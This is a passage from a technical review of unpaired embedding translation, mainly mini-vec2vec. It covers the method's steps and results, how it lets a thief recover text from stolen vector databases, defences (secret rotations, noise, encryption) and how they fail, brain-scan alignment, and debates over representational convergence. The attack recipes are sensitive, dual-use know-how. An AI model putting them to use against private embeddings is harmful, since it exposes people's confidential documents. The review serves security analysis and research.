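2. Divide each set into 20 clusters of nearby vectors and take each cluster's centre. The clusters should reflect recurring themes, which can appear in both sets even if no text does.
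3. Within each space, compute the cosine similarity between every two centres. Then find the pairing of clusters that makes the two tables of similarities agree best.
4. Repeat the clustering and matching 30 times, because single attempts are often wrong. Describe each text by its similarity to all the matched centres, which gives 600 numbers.
5. For each vector in the first set, find the 50 vectors in the second set with the most similar descriptions. Their average serves as its partner, forming a pseudo-pair.
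6. Fit an orthogonal map to the pseudo-pairs with the Procrustes formula.
7. Refine the map by applying it, finding new partners among the nearest neighbours in the target space, and fitting again.

Step 3 is the triangle example with 20 corners. If Sᴬ and Sᴮ are the two tables and π is a way of pairing the clusters, the method looks for the π that maximises

Σᵢ Σⱼ Sᴬ(i, j) · Sᴮ(π(i), π(j))

There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, so the program starts from one, swaps clusters to improve the total, and keeps the best result from 30 starts. Step 4 resembles Moschella and colleagues' use of anchor words, except that the program finds the anchors itself.

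The refinement runs for 50 to 100 rounds on samples of 10,000 vectors. Each round averages the new matrix with the old one, so the result may not be exactly orthogonal. A final pass matches 500 clusters instead of individual vectors. Dar found that one such pass improved the map but more passes made it slightly worse.

Dar tested all 20 directed pairs of vec2vec's five main encoders on 60,000 sentences from Natural Questions. Each test held out 8,192 sentences for evaluation and split the rest between the two encoders, giving each about 25,900 vectors with no sentences in common. Top-1 accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 for every pair, and the mean rank was at most 1.10. The largest gains over vec2vec were on its weakest pairs, with accuracy rising from 0.82 to 0.96 for E5 to GTR and from 0.84 to 0.98 for GTR to E5. Accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.96 for Stella to GTR.

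A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics processor for vec2vec. The method was also much more reliable. Dar reports failures only between GTR and GTE, where the program often settled on a worse map. Using 30 clusters instead of 20 made this rare, and even the failed runs had a top-1 accuracy of about 90%.

Morris had expected adversarial methods to keep outperforming the older alignment tools. Dar's mini-vec2vec closely resembles those tools, though it isn't one of them, and it matched or beat the adversarial method on almost every pair. Dar attributes this to stable landmarks and a small matching problem. The optimal transport baseline had to pair thousands of points, while mini-vec2vec begins by matching 20 cluster centres. The difficulty had been in finding the map, as it was when MUSE failed to find maps that existed between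 English word vectors.

This is better evidence for a shared shape than vec2vec's own results. A neural network could greatly distort one space to fit another, but a nearly orthogonal matrix can do little more than rotate or reflect it. Such a matrix can reach 96% accuracy among 8,192 candidates only if the two sets of embeddings already have much the same shape.

With mini-vec2vec, a thief needs almost no compute and an amount of data closer to Morris's estimate. The thief could also pick a good run more easily by repeating the process many times and checking whether the resulting maps agree. But both sets of sentences again came from Natural Questions, so the thief would still have to find similar text.

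### Rotation, noise and encryption

The founder of a vector database startup, one of those who had doubted Morris, planned to protect customers by applying a secret random rotation to their embeddings. Rotation leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so search works as before. But it also preserves the distances and angles within each set that mini-vec2vec relies on, so the method still works on stolen vectors and produces a correspondingly rotated map. Morris said that vec2vec could undo the rotation too.

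A thief who knows the text behind a few of the vectors has an even easier task. Kurilenko (2026), in *SHARD*, applied a secret rotation to a collection of 10,000 documents and tried to undo it with the Procrustes formula. The attack identified the right document 72% of the time with 50 known pairs and every time with 100. Kurilenko's defence divides the collection into cells and gives each cell its own rotation. With 256 cells, the attack needed 8,192 known pairs to reach 90% accuracy, up from 32 with a single cell. The defence leaves part of each vector unrotated so that search still works. Kurilenko does not present it as a cryptographic guarantee or test it against unpaired translation.

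Other secret transformations have similar weaknesses. Feng and colleagues point out that multiplying every vector by a secret number gives no protection, because an attacker can rescale the vectors to length 1. In *A Novel Semantic Manifold Alignment Attack against Embedding-to-Embedding Obfuscation in Privacy-Preserving LLMs*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) undid fixed secret substitutions of word-piece embeddings without any known pairs, by treating the substituted vectors as an unknown language.

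Noise destroys information rather than hiding it, but only strong noise gives a guarantee. The slight noise that Feng and colleagues tested hardly affected search, lowering nDCG, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1, by at most 0.013. However, a good part of the wording was still recoverable, and *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that removes noise before inverting the vectors. Kurilenko tested noise calibrated to differential privacy, a formal limit on how much the output can depend on any one record. At a strict setting, search became useless, with nDCG of at most 0.011, compared with 0.30 to 0.73 without noise on the study's benchmarks.

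Feng and colleagues propose replacing each document's embedding in the database with the embeddings of ten questions answerable from the document, which a language model writes. Word overlap between recovered text and the original document fell to between 0.21 and 0.33, and the change in nDCG ranged from a loss of 0.075 to a gain of 0.038. However, the database has to hold ten vectors per document, and the method probably offers little protection against attribute inference because the questions still concern the document's subject.

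Some cryptographic methods protect a user's search query but not the database. Kurilenko used homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute similarity scores for a query it cannot read. The top result never changed in 315 trials, but scoring 128 candidates typically took 2.4 to 3.0 seconds on a desktop computer and returned about 30 megabytes of data. The server's copy of the documents was not encrypted, so the method would not protect them from someone who stole that copy. Private information retrieval systems such as Tiptoe also hide the user's query.

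Ordinary encryption does protect a stolen copy. Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025), in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, encrypt both texts and vectors before storing them, so a thief has no geometry to match. Search quality should be unaffected, because the system decrypts the original vectors before comparing them with a query. Search is slower, though, because the server decrypts a user's whole private collection for each query, and the work grows with the number of documents. The security proof assumes that special hardware protects the keys while the system is running, so it covers a copied disk but not an intruder who can read the server's memory during a search.

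## 2026: brain data, the dispute over what converges, and interpretability

Mini-vec2vec needs only two sets of vectors, which don't have to come from text. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, used it to align brain scans from different people. Jha is also the first author of the vec2vec paper.

### Brain scans from eight people

The scans came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each viewed up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times per photograph, while functional MRI recorded activity in the visual parts of their brains. The team trained a separate encoder for each person that turns a scan into an embedding of 128 numbers. Each encoder learned to give similar embeddings to repeated viewings of the same photograph, without using anyone else's scans or an outside AI model.

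The team then ran mini-vec2vec on each pair of people, using only photographs that the other person had not seen, and required every map to be exactly orthogonal. Some random starts led to bad maps, so they made ten candidates for each of the 56 directed pairs. If the maps from person 1 to person 2 and from person 2 to person 3 are right, applying one after the other should give nearly the same result as the direct map from person 1 to person 3. The team picked the candidates that best met this test, called cycle consistency, over all such triples, without looking at any matches.

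A thief could choose between translators of stolen embeddings in the same way. The rule requires at least three spaces, but a thief with only one stolen database could create the other two by running their own encoders.

The team tested on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen. The table gives the share of photographs for which the right image came first, and the correlation between the distances among these images in one person's data and in another's.

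| Method | Right image first | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Scans, no alignment | 0.7% | 0.39 |
| Scans, optimal transport | 1.1% | 0.39 |
| Learned embeddings, optimal transport | 46.5% | 0.64 |
| Everyone mapped into a language model's space | 35% | 0.76 |
| Learned embeddings, unpaired rotations | 78% | 0.63 |
| Learned embeddings, rotations fitted with pairs | 88% | 0.63 |

Fitting all eight spaces to one common space raised the unpaired score from 78% to 82%. This goes further than vec2vec, which trained a separate latent space for each pair of encoders.

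Optimal transport matched nearly half the images using the learned embeddings but almost none using the scans themselves, so the encoder contributed a great deal. All eight embeddings came from the same encoder design and training objective, and Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the encoder's contribution from the brain's. The encoder may have removed noise that hid a shared geometry, or it may have pushed all eight spaces towards a similar shape.

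Brain embeddings from different people also resembled one another much more than they resembled embeddings from AI models. The team fitted maps from four vision and language models to the brain embeddings, this time with paired data. The best map restricted to a near-rotation ranked the right image first 29% of the time, and the best unrestricted linear map did so 51% of the time. The study is good evidence that people share a geometry, but much weaker evidence that AI models share it too.

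### A 60-degree gap and the right match

The table also shows that accurate matching doesn't require identical geometry. Mapping everyone into a language model's space gave the highest agreement on distances but less than half as many correct matches as the unpaired rotations.

The same is true of text. *mini-vec2vec* reports the average cosine between each rotated vector and its correct target, after subtracting the mean of each space. For the 20 directed pairs of encoders, these averages ranged from 0.49 to 0.71, although top-1 accuracy was never below 0.96.

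A cosine of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, can be enough to identify the correct target because the wrong candidates are usually much further away. Random vectors in 768 dimensions have cosines near 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. The closest of 8,191 random wrong candidates would typically reach about 0.14, well below 0.5. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, with texts on the same subject close together, so the margin is smaller than this calculation suggests, although it was evidently large enough.

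A vector of length 1 at 60 degrees to its target has a component of 0.5 along the target and 0.87 at right angles to it, so a quarter of its squared length lies along the target. At a cosine of 0.7, about half does. These cosines are calculated after subtracting the mean, so they aren't comparable with vec2vec's, which include it. The mean carries no information about any particular text, so the centred figures are the better guide to how much geometry the encoders share, which is far from all of it.

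### What converges as models improve

Huh and colleagues found that vision and language models agree more on nearest neighbours as the models improve. In 2026, several groups disputed whether this agreement extends to the overall shape of the models' representation spaces.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by a Swiss team, identifies two ways in which larger models can score higher by chance. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which uses all the distances at once, gives unrelated vectors a positive score when they have many dimensions relative to the number of samples. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, so larger models have more chances at a high score.

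To correct for this, the team repeatedly shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and recomputed the best score each time. If s is the real score and c is a threshold that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if s is below c.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A corrected version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no similarity, so the models matched on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart those items were. The team proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that only local neighbourhoods converge.

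Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute the lost trend to how this correction handles the maximum over layers. The threshold comes from the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a larger one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55. Their corrected scores are 0.17 and 0.11, so the smaller model now ranks higher.

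Similarly, for the LLaMA-1 language models, the correlation between model size and CKA went from 0.68 before correction to −0.85 after. For the Pythia family, it changed little, from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families they tested.

This reopens the question of global convergence but doesn't settle it, because two of the families had only three model sizes each and the trends depended on how the researchers prepared the vectors. With a different normalisation, larger BLOOMZ models agreed less with vision models than smaller ones did, on both the neighbour measure and CKA.

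You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated the scale of the comparison from its strictness. They compared each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the points. Agreement on these links grew with model capability, much as neighbour overlap did, and remained after the Swiss team's correction. You, Jang and colleagues took this as evidence of global convergence in structure. But a spanning tree always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links two models shared, so the measure is mostly local.

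You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more its two lengths differed. At a strict setting, where a link loses 63% of its weight if its lengths differ by 1%, the scores fell to about 6% of their original values. At a milder setting, where it takes a 10% difference to lose about that much weight, the scores kept 35% to 39%. Typical differences were therefore probably between 10% and 20%. More tellingly, the scores also grew less with model capability as the test became stricter.

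Even the neighbour result depends on the number of pictures tested. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2026 study, co-written by Alexei Efros, in which neighbour overlap between vision and language models fell sharply on much larger sets of pictures. In Shi and colleagues' own test, overlap in the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. The ten nearest neighbours are closer together in a larger set, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions. The overlap expected by chance fell even faster, so the measured overlap went from about twice that level to about 14 times it.

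These disputes have limited bearing on vec2vec because they mainly concern vision and language models, and whether agreement grows with scale. Translating between two text encoders requires only that those two already agree well enough. Mini-vec2vec starts from widely spaced cluster centres, so it could not succeed if text encoders agreed only on close neighbours. However, if the Aristotelian view is right about images and text, rotations learned without paired examples should work poorly between them. Differences in the distances between embeddings would also limit the precision of translated vectors, which is needed to recover a text's wording.

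### When models provably agree up to rotation

Shi and colleagues also prove when two training runs reach the same geometry, in two simplified models.

One is a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input x to a shorter vector Ex and rebuilds it as WEx. If V is any invertible matrix, replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, so an embedding and a stretched copy of it fit the data equally well. When training takes very small steps, the random starting weights determine the stretch, and two runs almost surely differ in geometry however much data is used. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the best solutions for a given set of data differ only by a rotation or reflection. In simulations without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size matched in distances within the set tolerance. With weight decay, pairs matched reliably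 from 4,096 examples.

The other model covers contrastive learning, in which a model learns to tell related pairs from random ones. Huh and colleagues used the same idealised learner in their argument for convergence, and the developers of E5 and GTE trained those encoders contrastively. With enough data, two learners with the same objective reach the same distances, so an orthogonal map joins them. With two different contrastive objectives, they agree only on the order of the distances. A squared distance D in one space becomes

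2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

in the other, where t is a training setting called the temperature. If t is 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. Every point keeps the same neighbours, but no rotation can turn one space into the other.

This gives some theoretical support to the strong hypothesis, whose formal statement requires a shared objective. But the proof assumes a finite set of possible inputs and perfect training. In simulations, nearly all pairs of learners with different objectives agreed on the exact order of distances among eight inputs only after about 17 billion examples. When real image networks were trained with the two objectives on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs failed the test of agreement on neighbours.

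In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a different theory of why models might share neighbourhoods without sharing coordinates. They generated artificial languages with the same abstract grammar but different surface rules and symbols. Models trained separately on two such languages gave a sentence and its translation similar neighbourhoods, especially in the middle layers. The similarity was incomplete because a model also needs the surface details to predict the next word. A single model trained on both languages represented them along the same directions only if enough of the training sentences mixed the two.

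### Shared training data and non-semantic cues

Vec2vec may succeed because the encoders learned from much the same text, rather than because of a universal geometry. RoBERTa's training text included BERT's, which was Wikipedia and a collection of books. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) cites evidence that overlap in datasets and tasks makes models more similar.

Jha and colleagues point to their results on tweets and on diseases too rare to appear in the translators' training passages. This text was new to the translators, but the encoders may have seen it in training, so these tests can't rule out that the encoders agree because of shared training data.

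Experiments that control the training data are more informative. Hartmann and colleagues used word vectors trained on two samples of Wikipedia with no text in common, and an orthogonal map could still match nearly all the words. Similar geometry therefore doesn't require the same documents, though both samples covered the same subjects in the same style. Doshi and colleagues used two languages that shared no low-level symbols, but the languages were artificial and had the same deep structure by design. A more decisive test would be to train two text encoders from scratch on very different sources, such as news and fiction, and then try to translate between their embeddings.

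Embeddings may also carry cues that have little to do with meaning, such as how common a text's words are. Some earlier tools for aligning word vectors used word frequencies directly. A few crude cues could not pick out one passage among 8,192, but a detailed record of its words could. Top-1 accuracy therefore doesn't show whether embeddings capture a passage's meaning or only its words. The disease test has the same weakness wherever a hospital record contains the words of the disease's description. Paraphrases would make a better test because they keep the meaning and change the words.

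The brain study has a visual version of this problem. An encoder using only V1, a brain area that responds to simple features such as edges, still identified repeated images within one person 54% of the time, compared with 82% for the larger region used in the main experiments. Part of the match between people may therefore come from how the photographs look rather than what they depict.

### From document embeddings to internal activations

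Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing text. They often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from these vectors, such as whether a statement is true. If two models share a geometry, researchers could reuse one model's probe on the other. Suppose a probe scores an activation a in the first model by the dot product w · a, and the second model's activation for the same text is Ra, where R is a rotation. Then the probe Rw gives the same score in the second model, because Rw · Ra = w · a. The same rotation could also carry over features, which are directions that represent particular concepts. A feature with no counterpart in the other model might represent a concept that the other model lacks.

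Vec2vec did not test any of this. It translated document embeddings, one vector per text, from encoders trained to make that vector reflect the text's overall meaning. A language model has an activation for every token at every layer, and these activations also hold information about grammar, position and the next word.

Interpretability researchers also have less need for unpaired methods than an attacker with stolen embeddings does. Anyone who can read two models' activations can usually run the same text through both and get as many pairs as they want. Unpaired translation would be useful mainly for stored activations whose original inputs are lost or private.

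Finding missing concepts would be harder still. If activations aligned only as well as text embeddings do under mini-vec2vec, the alignment would leave half to three-quarters of a vector's squared length unexplained, and most of that might be noise or a poor fit. Even within one model, the features found are not fully stable. Shi and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders, a common tool for extracting features, found only some of the same features when run with different random seeds.

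Usama and Chang tested whether a probe carries over between language models. They gave 14 models the same 800 problems and trained a probe for each model to predict whether that model's answers were right. The probes were correct 66% of the time on the other models, a very small gain over the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. However, Usama and Chang describe no translation step between the models, so their result is a poor guide to how well a translated probe would work. They cite a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues in which linear maps between language models did transfer behaviour, but neither study tested unpaired alignment.

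Usama and Chang's main finding is that models can have similar representations but reason differently. They split each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be right. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), except in mathematics, where the reverse was true. Usama and Chang conclude that findings about how models process input should carry over to other models, but findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't.

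A high CKA score may reflect shared architecture more than anything learned, since untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 in one comparison and trained ones only 0.612. The reported scores also lack the Swiss team's correction for chance, and some come from only about 200 problems. Low agreement in late layers doesn't prove that models reason differently either, because those layers prepare output in each model's own vocabulary.

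Usama and Chang also removed the directions that predicted correctness and found that only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. They infer that models share this information without using it. But these directions could reflect how hard a problem is, which a model would not need to work out the answer.

The middle layers are probably the best place to try unpaired translation of activations. Usama and Chang found high agreement between models in those layers, and Doshi and colleagues' theory predicts that agreement peaks there.
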